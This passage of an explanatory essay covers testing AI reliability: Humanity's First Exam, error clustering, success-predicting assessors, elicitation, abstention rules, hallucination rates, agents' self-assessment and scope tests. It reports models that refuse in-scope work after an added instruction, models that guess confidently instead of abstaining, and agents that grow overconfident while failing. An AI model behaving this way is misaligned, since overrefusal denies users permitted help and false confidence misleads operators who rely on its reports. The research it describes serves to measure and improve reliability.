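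Testers have to assume that success on one request is evidence of success on similar ones if they want to do better with fewer trials. Whether that assumption holds depends on how errors are distributed.

### Humanity's First Exam

The best recent evidence on this comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), which Google released on 24 November 2026. The test has 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

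Kelly and colleagues started with AI mistakes that people had shared on social media. They assembled a pilot set of 500 prompts and used it to identify 23 narrow abilities, such as following a formatting rule or doing basic arithmetic. They then wrote new "seed" prompts, each intended to test one ability. A seed had to be simple to explain, easy for a non-expert, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong.

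Kelly and colleagues also tested each candidate four times on each of five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They kept a candidate only if at least one model made at least one mistake. This left 321 seeds. The final exam uses 136 of them, which cover 20 of the abilities.

Each seed belongs to a family of four prompts. The other three change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). At least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly. The models worked without web search or code, and Kelly and colleagues left out longer tasks so that the results would reflect the model rather than its tools. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 79 families include images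 and 57 are text only, and that Google keeps 432 prompts private to stop developers from training on them.

The main score is deliberately strict. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. The top five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but got all 16 answers right for an average of only 85.8% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% of families. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on families, Claude Fable 5.2 73.7%, and the weakest model 18.6%.

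On a looser score, which requires only one success in four tries, all five leaders reached 100%. The difference between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst. The leaders could therefore succeed in their weak spots on this exam, but not reliably, and a user who could recognise a right answer would probably get one by asking again.

### Errors that come in clusters

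If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right $0.97^{16} \approx 61\%$ of the time. The five leading models did much better. For GPT-6.2 Astra, independent errors would give $0.978^{16} \approx 70\%$, but its actual rate was 92.4%.

The errors must therefore have clustered in a few families. Astra's single-try error rate of 2.2% means an average of $16 \times 0.022 = 0.35$ wrong answers per family. Since only 7.6% of families contained any, those families averaged about $0.35/0.076 \approx 4.6$ wrong answers each. If the errors had been independent, 30% of families would have contained a wrong answer, but usually just one.

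If models are very reliable on most kinds of easy question and unreliable on a few, a description of the competence boundary could exclude most of the errors with a short list of exceptions. The list could begin with visual perception, which accounted for 73% of all wrong answers on the exam, although only 58% of the prompts included an image. Per prompt, models therefore made at least about twice as many errors with images as without. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with errors on text.

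Repeated trials also add less information than their number suggests, because answers within a family tend to be right or wrong together. Four tries at each of 544 prompts produce 2,176 answers, but the exam is closer to a sample of 136. Kelly and colleagues therefore calculate their margins of error by resampling whole families. By a rough calculation, a score of 92.4% on 136 families has a margin of four or five percentage points either way. For the same reason, a railway company that sent its chatbot one refund email 299 times would learn a lot about how it handles that email but little about how it handles other refund requests.

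### The effect of choosing questions that models fail

The exam does not measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues discarded every candidate question on which the five models made no mistakes. The number of such questions in ordinary life is unknown and probably enormous. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) made a similar selection for *Humanity's Last Exam*, rejecting expert-level questions that existing models could answer. Low early scores on such a test are partly a result of this selection.

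The filter also selects some prompts by chance. If each of the five models would answer a prompt correctly 98% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 tries is 33%. About a third of such prompts would therefore qualify, and most models would do well on them when retested.

Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, writes that the best model fails roughly one in thirteen easy questions on repeated tries. That figure is the share of question families in which at least one of 16 answers was wrong, and all the families were developed from questions with a history of failure. On a single try, Astra got about one answer in 45 wrong.

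The choice of models for the filter may also have influenced the ranking. Two of the five came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share weaknesses with older ones from the same developer, the exam contains more questions that test the weaknesses of Google's and Anthropic's models than of OpenAI's. OpenAI's models took the top two places and may well be the most consistent, but the filter weakens the evidence for that.

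There is also no good evidence here that people are more reliable than the leading models on these questions. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the leading models' scores, although the raters may have seen only the seeds. If human errors were independent, people with that accuracy would get all 16 answers right for 21% of families. Human errors presumably cluster as well, so the real figure would be higher.

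The exam shows that the best models of late 2026 still have weak spots among questions most people can answer, and that single-try accuracy does not show how the errors are distributed. Some evaluators now report consistency separately. Princeton's *Agent*, a page of evaluation results, lists an accuracy of 62.8% and a consistency of 0.61 for GPT-5.5 on one benchmark, and 79.5% and 0.84 on another.

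### Predicting success on a single request

The railway company wants to know whether its chatbot will succeed on the email that has just arrived. An assessor is a second model that predicts this, such as the program that Zhou and colleagues trained on demand levels. Developers train the assessor on the first model's results for requests that were not in the first model's training data. In an experiment that Zhou and colleagues cite, people predicted GPT-4's successes only marginally better than chance, so an assessor doesn't need to be very accurate to improve on human predictions.

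Some assessors predict whether a model will succeed from the text of the request alone. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for such predictions, converts each request into numbers in one of four ways, ranging from counts of short sequences to embeddings from OpenAI. One of three standard classifiers then learns to separate successes from failures. Combining these assessors with 41 language models gives 492 pairs of model and assessor. Because the assessors don't use the model's internals or its answer, they can work with a model whose developer keeps its internals secret.

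A prompt's grammar alone can partly predict how well a model performs. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (2026) examines prompts for requirements engineering, the work of specifying what software must do. The best method accounted for about 40% of the variation in performance, on average. For one measure of performance, the full set of features accounted for 42%, and the grammatical relations between words alone accounted for 37.5%. This correlation doesn't show that simpler grammar would make the model succeed.

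An assessor can also use the model's internal state. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, to predict the model's success rate on mathematics and coding problems. The probes use activity from after the model has processed the question but before it has written anything, so each question can be sent to whichever model is most likely to answer it correctly. Asking the model directly is less dependable. Every model in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) overestimated its success on coding tasks. Training probes requires access to the model's internals, and the assessor has to run the model many times on each training question to measure its success rate.

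Zhou and colleagues describe another method for cases with few past results. It starts with the demands of each question, treats the model's abilities as unknowns, and updates its estimates of them after every result. It then gives the probability that the model will succeed on a new question with known demands.

Suppose the chatbot answers 900 of 1,000 emails correctly, and an assessor marks 200 as risky, including 80 of the 100 failures. If staff answer those 200, the chatbot succeeds on 780 of the remaining 800, or 97.5%. With a stricter setting, the assessor might mark 400 emails and catch 95 of the failures. The chatbot would then succeed on 595 of the remaining 600, or 99.2%, but staff would answer 305 emails that it could have handled. Any imperfect assessor involves a similar tradeoff between catching failures and giving staff emails that the chatbot could handle.

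An assessor also reduces the testing needed, because the company can test the requests the assessor accepts as a single group instead of testing 1,000 kinds of request separately. If the chatbot succeeds on all of 299 requests chosen at random from that group, the company has 95% confidence that it fails on less than 1% of them. This failure rate is an average, so the chatbot could still fail on a rare kind of email that the assessor wrongly accepts.

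### Searching for weak regions

A tester can choose tasks that are likely to show where a model fails, instead of sampling evenly. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) does this for programs that play simple games. Its algorithm first watches an agent carry out random tasks and records what changes, in words that a user would understand. In a game resembling *The Legend of Zelda*, it might record that a monster went from alive to dead. It then works out when the agent can cause that change. For each possible condition, such as the player standing next to the monster, it compares rival descriptions in which the condition must be true, must be false or makes no difference. It chooses a task on which two of the descriptions predict different results, has the agent try it, and discards whichever description was wrong.

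The result is a readable description of what the agent can do and under what conditions. But the method assumes that the agent always does the same thing in the same situation, so one try is enough to answer each question. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so one try shows very little, and there is no complete list of conditions to test.

*EvalTree* (2025) sorts the questions in a language model benchmark into a tree of skills, from broad to narrow, and looks for branches on which a model scores badly. The result is a weakness profile, a list of those skills in plain language, such as "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles". The user chooses how low a score counts as a weakness, just as a competence boundary needs a success threshold.

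A search over many skills will find some weaknesses that don't exist. If a model has a 90% chance of success on every question and is tested on 1,000 skills with 20 questions each, it will score 70% or less on about 11 of the skills by luck alone. The remedy is to retest any apparent weakness with new questions and report only the second result.

Evaluations can also miss weaknesses because they try each prompt only a few times. If a model fails on a prompt 5% of the time, four tries will show no failures 81% of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ranks prompts that have shown no failures so far by how likely more tries are to produce one. The ranking uses the prompt's language, its meaning, and its relation to neighbouring prompts. This can save many trials if errors cluster among similar prompts, as they do within the families of Humanity's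 First Exam.

Searches like these work well for showing that a weakness exists, but they can't measure how often users will run into it, because the tester went looking for failures instead of sampling what users ask. The railway company needs both a search to find the kinds of email the model handles badly and a random sample to find out how common they are.

### Failed tests and better prompts

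A model that passes a fair test often enough has the capability in at least one set-up, but a model that fails may have been limited by the prompt, the tools or the number of tries. Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full ability, for example by rewriting prompts, allowing more computing time, adding tools or training the model further. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an observation by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research that models which fail without examples or tools often succeed when testers provide better conditions. On this view, a statement about what a model can do applies only to one configuration unless it includes an account of how the testers elicited the ability.

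*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) is designed to separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, the software that manages the model's steps and tools. The study runs five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with each of three scaffolds on the same tasks from GAIA, a test for AI assistants. If each model had been tested with a different scaffold, nobody could tell how much of the difference in scores came from the models. The study also notes that METR treats its time horizons as reasonable lower bounds because results depend partly on the scaffold.

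A tester can never say that elicitation is complete. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that there will always be some way to improve a model's score. When testing for dangerous capabilities, it aims for the improvement that a motivated attacker could achieve, but it calls the appropriate amount of effort an open question. A developer might release a model after it fails such a test, and someone might then discover a technique that makes it succeed.

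*LLM Capability Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests reporting an inner and an outer region. The inner region contains what tests have shown the model can do, and the outer region contains everything they have not ruled out. The gap between them measures uncertainty about where the boundary lies. Better elicitation expands the inner region, and well-chosen new tests narrow the gap. The outer region is much harder to establish, because ruling something out requires confidence that no better prompt exists.

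When a company has frozen its product, failures in testing are strong evidence about that product, though only weak evidence about what the model could do in another set-up. If the railway chatbot fails on 3 of 20 randomly chosen emails, its failure rate is almost certainly above 1%, because a chatbot with a 1% failure rate would fail on 3 or more only about one time in 1,000. A better prompt might reduce the failures, but the company would then need to test the new set-up.

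### How results expire

The best prompt for one model may be a poor choice for its successor. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compares three ways of asking models to solve the same 100 mathematics problems:

| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 88% | 97% |
| With a request for step-by-step reasoning | 93% | 99% |
| With a set of rules that constrain the reasoning | 97% | 97% |

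The rules helped GPT-4o, but GPT-5 did slightly better without them. The difference for GPT-5 was only two problems, which could easily be luck, but on the full benchmark of about 1,300 problems it scored 96.4% with the simple request and 94.0% with the rules. A tester who kept the old model's best prompt would have underestimated the new model.

Each change of model or tool therefore puts old results in doubt, and few testers can repeat 1.5 million trials each time. A smaller check can catch large changes. After an update, 59 straight successes on refund emails would rule out a failure rate of 5% or more. But if the update had raised the rate from 0.5% to 2%, the chatbot would still have a 30% chance of passing. According to *Frontier Lag*, the UK AI Security Institute considers any benchmark result meaningful only as a snapshot in time.

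Tests also become outdated as developers fix the errors that the tests expose. To keep Humanity's First Exam difficult, Google is running a competition until 15 December in which the public can submit everyday questions that current models get wrong. Each new round of questions will probably make new scores harder to compare with earlier ones.

A test result can become outdated even if the product doesn't change. Suppose the railway chatbot succeeds on 99.5% of emails about cancelled trains and 90% of those about missed connections. If nine in ten emails are about cancelled trains, its overall success rate is 98.6%. If a new timetable then causes so many missed connections that half the emails are about them, the rate falls to 94.8%. If the company recorded its test results separately for each kind of email, as Gans recommends, it can calculate the new rate without running more trials.

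## Whether a model can recognise its own limits

Testing shows the railway company how often its chatbot fails, and an assessor flags emails that look risky. If the chatbot could predict which emails it would get wrong, the company wouldn't need a written boundary, because the chatbot would answer the emails it could handle and pass the rest to staff. Its predictions could also adjust when a new prompt or tool moved the boundary, whereas someone would have to update a written list. In Gans's model, such signals would let a user cross the short spans and avoid the long ones.

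For this to work, the chatbot has to estimate its chance of success on each email and then act sensibly on the estimate. The second step is easier because there is a simple rule for it.

### When to answer

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some target $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

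$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p > t$, so the best policy is to answer above the target and abstain below it.

For $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The paper misprints this as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67%.) A model that is 80% likely to be right would score an average of $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points by answering, so it should answer. At 70%, the average is $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, so it should abstain. The penalty rises to 9 points at $t = 0.9$ and falls to zero at $t = 0$, as in an ordinary exam.

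The company can work out $t$ from its own costs. If a right answer saves it \$2 compared with passing the email to staff, and a wrong one costs it \$18, answering saves money on average when $2p > 18(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is right. This holds when $p$ is above 90%.

If the model's confidence always equalled its true chance of success, this rule would reproduce the competent region for a success threshold of $t$, apart from cases exactly on the edge. Calibration is a weaker property because it only requires stated confidence to match the actual success rate across all the cases given that confidence. A chatbot that answers 84.5% of emails correctly and states 84.5% confidence for every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which emails to hand over. For that, it must also discriminate, which means giving higher confidence to the emails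 it will get right than to those it will get wrong.

### Coverage and errors

Coverage is the share of requests that a system answers. Raising $t$ lowers coverage, and with a well-calibrated model it also lowers the error rate among the remaining answers. Suppose a calibrated chatbot receives 1,000 emails. It is 99% confident about 500 of them, 90% about 200, and 80%, 60% and 30% about 100 each.

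| Answers if confidence exceeds | Coverage | Error rate among answered emails | Total score, at 3 points per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 15.5% | 380 |
| 50% | 90% | 9.4% | 560 |
| 75% | 80% | 5.6% | 620 |
| 85% | 70% | 3.6% | 600 |
| 95% | 50% | 1.0% | 480 |

With a penalty of 3, the best cutoff is 75%, as the rule predicts. The error rate at that cutoff is only 5.6%, because the chatbot's confidence in most of the answers it gives is well above 75%. A company that wanted an error rate of 1% would have to give half the emails to staff.

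An error rate means little unless we also know the model's coverage, the share of questions it answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be useless for most of what people ask a general-purpose model.

### Why models guess

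In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces plausible but false answers to pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the paper's analysis predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

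Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading tests discourages this. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of $1/365$, while "I don't know" scores 0. A model that always guesses will therefore tend to rank above one that has the same knowledge but admits ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" might still score lower than a passable answer containing a hallucination.

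"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes writing confidence targets into the instructions of the main benchmarks. It argues that adding more specialised hallucination tests would not be enough, because the main benchmarks would still reward guessing.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts this account of grading but describes another incentive: developers also train models on people's ratings, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. New benchmark rules would not remove that incentive.

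Users also sometimes want a model to guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, says a model should never make up facts, but attempts that might fail can be useful in work such as coding. When a proof checker rejects every wrong proof, a failed attempt uses only computing time, so the right confidence target is close to 0 and ordinary grading is appropriate. Kalai and colleagues nevertheless want confidence targets in SWE-bench, which grades software fixes by running tests. Whether they are right depends on whether users of such fixes have tests as good as the benchmark's.

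A model may also be unable to follow a target even when the instructions state one. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), most methods that reward right answers, penalise errors and permit abstention train a single fixed attitude to risk into the model. A model trained this way would be equally cautious for the railway company and a pub quiz team. An earlier attempt to train a model to follow whatever target the prompt gave did not make it behave differently for different targets. The paper offers a new training method for this purpose.

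### Guessing rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics when it launched in November 2025. For each model, the firm reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. People often describe it as how often a model guesses when it doesn't know.

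The rates for leading models differ enormously. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. The firm's figures from October were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. (The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort, and Google's ran at high effort.)

A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong, because the denominator leaves out every question it got right. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which was 54 for Carbon and 48 for Opus 5.5. Combining the two figures gives a rough picture of each model's results, if partial answers count as unanswered:

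| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 59% | 65% |
| Wrong answers | 5% | 17% |
| Error rate among answered questions | 7% | 21% |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 59 | 65 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 ($t = 0.5$) | 54 | 48 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 ($t = 0.9$) | 18 | -91 |

Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly and would score higher under ordinary grading. Carbon scores higher once a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns. The last row is a little unfair to Opus 5.5, since nobody told it that errors would lose 9 points, and it might have abstained more often if it had known.

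When the test launched, a model could already know more than another and still be more likely to guess when it didn't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly with a hallucination rate of 81%, while the much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly with a rate of 26%. By the formula above, Haiku's net score would have been about -6, higher than GPT-5's score of about -10.

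These figures weaken the claim that grading explains why models guess. Developers compete on much the same benchmarks, yet their models' rates in late 2026 ran from 4% to 59%. Grading may encourage guessing, but it evidently doesn't force a developer to release a model that guesses. Rates can also fall quickly. On the test's older question set, OpenAI's rate dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). (The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a revised set without the easiest questions, so it doesn't show that the newer model guesses more.)

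However, a low rate doesn't prove that a model knows its own limits, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%. Judging Argon's caution would require knowing how many of the declined questions it would have answered correctly, which the rate doesn't measure. A wrong answer also isn't always a guess, because a model can assign high confidence to something false.

### Predicting success before starting

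An agent about to start a job that will take hours needs to estimate its chances of success before it has an answer to examine. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question, without reference to any particular answer. The models did well, and some of the skill carried over to new kinds of task, but they were poorly calibrated there. This is a problem because users most need a warning when a task is unfamiliar.

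More recent experiments cover work with several steps. The 2025 study *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, which found every model overconfident about coding, also measured discrimination on the same 1,140 short Python tasks. Most models gave higher estimates of success to the tasks they went on to solve, more often than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models improved from one to the next.

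The researchers then offered each model a series of nine coding contracts. A successful contract earned $1 and a failed one cost $1, and half the contracts were beyond the model's ability. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that accepted only those it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. After each attempt, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

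Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted too many contracts at first, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. It had mostly become more selective, and was hardly any better at telling feasible contracts from impossible ones. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and earned roughly nothing. Every model tested still overestimated its chances of success after repeated failures.

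The models' decisions were nonetheless close to rational given their own estimates. Each accepted a contract when its stated chance of success was above a fairly consistent cutoff, which is close to the abstention rule. Their decisions were bad because their estimates were too high. The chatbot in the earlier example would have the same problem if it stated 80% confidence for the emails on which its true chance of success was 60%. It would answer those too, and its score would fall from 620 to 560.

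In the longest experiment, ten models worked on 499 real software problems, taking up to 70 actions on each, such as running a command. After every action, the researchers asked the model how likely it was to eventually solve the problem. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the model got to know the problem. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on the ones they would fail. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

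An agent like this is least likely to ask for help late in a failing job, when it has used most of its time and may have made changes that someone has to undo. But several Sonnet models distinguished successes from failures much better when asked to reflect on the work they had submitted. For easily reversed work, a check at the end may therefore be more useful than a forecast at the start.

The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old, so current models may be more or less overconfident. The researchers also had to switch off reasoning in the first two experiments, since a model that reasons could solve the task before predicting whether it would succeed. The study had no human baseline, and people also estimate their own chances badly. It cites work on trivia questions and drawings in which models' predictions were about as good as people's, or better.

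Models also have trouble predicting other things about themselves. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) found that even the most capable models it tested had difficulty predicting whether they would refuse a request or find a question difficult. When asked to write questions beyond their ability, nearly all the models wrote factual questions they could clearly answer.

More encouragingly, *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured models' confidence before and after reasoning and found that translating the tasks into an underrepresented language changed calibration little. The internal probes described in the last section are also encouraging, since they suggest that a model has some of the information needed for good self-assessment even when its stated confidence reflects it poorly.

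### Recognising the limits of an assigned scope

If a passenger asks the refund chatbot for help with chemistry homework, it can probably answer correctly, with high and justified confidence. The company would still want it to decline, because homework is outside its assigned scope. A refund claim involving three train operators and a missed ferry is within its scope but may be beyond its competence. The abstention rule can make the chatbot decline the ferry claim, but not the homework request, because its confidence there is high.

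Scope should be the easier limit to recognise, since the company can write it into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep to such instructions. They wrote system prompts for 21 specialised assistants, including ones for banking and for scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt set out the assistant's role, what it should and shouldn't handle, and a polite fallback reply.

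Lei and colleagues gave each assistant 50 questions within its scope, written by GPT-5 and checked by three people, and 3,351 off-topic questions from MMLU. For a harder version, they had a language model disguise each off-topic question as part of the assistant's job without changing the underlying question. They repeated everything in Chinese and Hindi for the open models. A right answer to an off-topic question counted as a failure.

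These are some of the English results:

| Model | Accepted in-scope questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

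Lei and colleagues conclude that all the models they evaluated remain highly unsafe in this respect. That fairly describes most of the open models, but it seems too harsh on Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did well on all three measures and have since had several successors. Some of the disguised questions may also be less off-topic than the scoring implies. For example, a bank's customer might reasonably ask a percentage question that has been reworded to be about interest on a savings account.

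A human-resources assistant built on Llama-3.3 refused off-topic questions less often after it had accepted a single disguised one. Its refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain off-topic questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones.

Lei and colleagues then added a short instruction after each user's message. When the instruction was to forget the text above and concentrate on the system prompt, Llama-3.3 refused 85.4% of disguised questions, up from 4.2%, and still accepted 98.3% of in-scope ones. Its combined score, which balances acceptance against refusal, rose from 54 to 95. An instruction to restate the question in its simplest form before replying raised the score to 77.

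The instruction about the system prompt made two other models refuse many in-scope questions. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 93.8% of disguised questions, up from 37.3%, but accepted only 56.6% of in-scope questions, down from 96.7%. Gemma-3 (27B) accepted barely a third of in-scope questions. These two models had mainly become more likely to refuse, whereas Llama-3.3 had become better at telling the two kinds of question apart. A developer who looked only at refusals would have counted all three as successes.

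A separate detector can also flag requests outside a model's scope. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, use a sparse autoencoder to list the features active in each layer of a small Google model. From in-scope examples alone, their program learns which features in one layer tend to follow which features in the layer before, and it flags requests whose pattern is unusual. In an early version, adding these transitions raised from 84% to 92% the chance that the program would rank an out-of-scope text as more unusual than an in-scope one. Requests close to the edge of the scope were much harder, and performance dropped sharply on a data set with 150 narrow purposes, many of which activated overlapping features. A detector like this might easily tell refund requests from chemistry questions but confuse them with compensation claims.

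### Errors without a warning sign

Abstaining can prevent an error only if something distinguishes the error from a right answer. Low confidence is one sign, and disagreement between repeated answers to the same question is another. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one person's birthday, which would have alerted anyone who asked three times.

Models can be highly confident in wrong answers. In *Beyond Calibration*, models were least confident when their reasoning had gone wrong, but hallucinated answers had the highest confidence, averaging 0.84 before reasoning and 0.76 after. If that pattern holds generally, a confidence threshold will catch many reasoning errors but let through many invented facts. Bhatia's puzzle-solving network is an extreme case of misplaced confidence, as it was almost certain of its first wrong moves.

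Kalai and colleagues describe two sources of error that would be hard for any model to detect. Training text contains falsehoods, and a model may learn a widely repeated one as firmly as it learns a fact. A request can also leave out something that only the user knows. For example, someone who asks about phones but means landlines may get a good answer about mobile phones, because nothing in the question shows that they meant landlines.

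The world can also change after training. Suppose the railway changes a refund rule overnight and nobody updates the chatbot. Of the 500 emails it answers with 99% confidence, 10 now need a different answer. It gets all 10 wrong, along with about 5 others, so its error rate on this group is 3% instead of 1%. Raising the cutoff from 75% to 95% would not catch these 10, and it would send 300 other emails to staff, 260 of which the chatbot would have answered correctly. Only information from outside, such as the text of the new rule or a passenger's complaint, would reveal the mistake.

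## Explaining a boundary to users

When a chatbot sounds just as confident when it is wrong, the user may be the only one who can prevent harm, by not making the request or by checking the answer. Few users have test results to consult, so most judge a model by what they have already seen it do.

### How people generalise from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed participants a question and asked how likely an unnamed language model was to answer it correctly. They then showed participants how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks.

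For most random pairs of questions, the estimate didn't change. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and collected 18,972 judgements in which such pairs were over-represented. Given one pair that changed an estimate and one that didn't, the best program correctly identified which was which 81% of the time, so people generalise in fairly regular ways. Its average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

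People's regular habits of judging what a model can do can still mislead them, and a more capable model can then do worse on the questions they choose to give it. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who recognises the first model's limits asks it only about arithmetic and gets only right answers. Someone who sees the second model do multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects, and if they ask about each equally often, a third of the answers will be wrong.

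Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in real models by combining the program's predictions of people's beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. A model scores higher when people are predicted to be confident about the questions it gets right and doubtful about those it gets wrong. For a user who relies on a model when at least 50% confident, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. For a user who needs 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca scored best, at 0.392.

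The gap at the 99% threshold is small, and the score there depends almost entirely on how confident people are that a model will correctly answer the questions it actually gets wrong. By a rough calculation, that confidence would be a little over 60% for either model. GPT-4 presumably got far fewer questions wrong. If it failed on 20% of questions and Alpaca on 60% (invented rates), people who relied on each model in proportion to their confidence would accept wrong answers to about 13% of all questions from GPT-4 and 37% from Alpaca. The result is good evidence that people could not foresee GPT-4's errors any better than a weak model's, but it doesn't show that they would have been safer with Alpaca.

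### Projecting human difficulty

People make these judgements partly because they assume that a model finds the same things hard as they do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them and the average person 67%, but the problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. Participants expected it to do worse on them, lowering their estimate of its chance of success by about 3 points for each 10-point rise in the share of people who got a problem wrong. They also lost more faith in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than a hard one.

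The same researchers ran a field experiment with 905 current or expecting parents and a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Each parent saw useless answers that the chatbot had given. Some were mistakes a person might make, like answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others were strange, like replying with advice on baby food. Parents had rated both kinds as equally useless. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the reasonable mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so the strange errors put people off a tool that might have helped them.

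A later experiment did not find the expected reaction to easy errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants did lower their general expectations of AI slightly more after easy errors. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an unhuman pattern of errors as long as it is easy to learn. In this experiment, the errors followed the complexity of the diagrams, which anyone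 could see.

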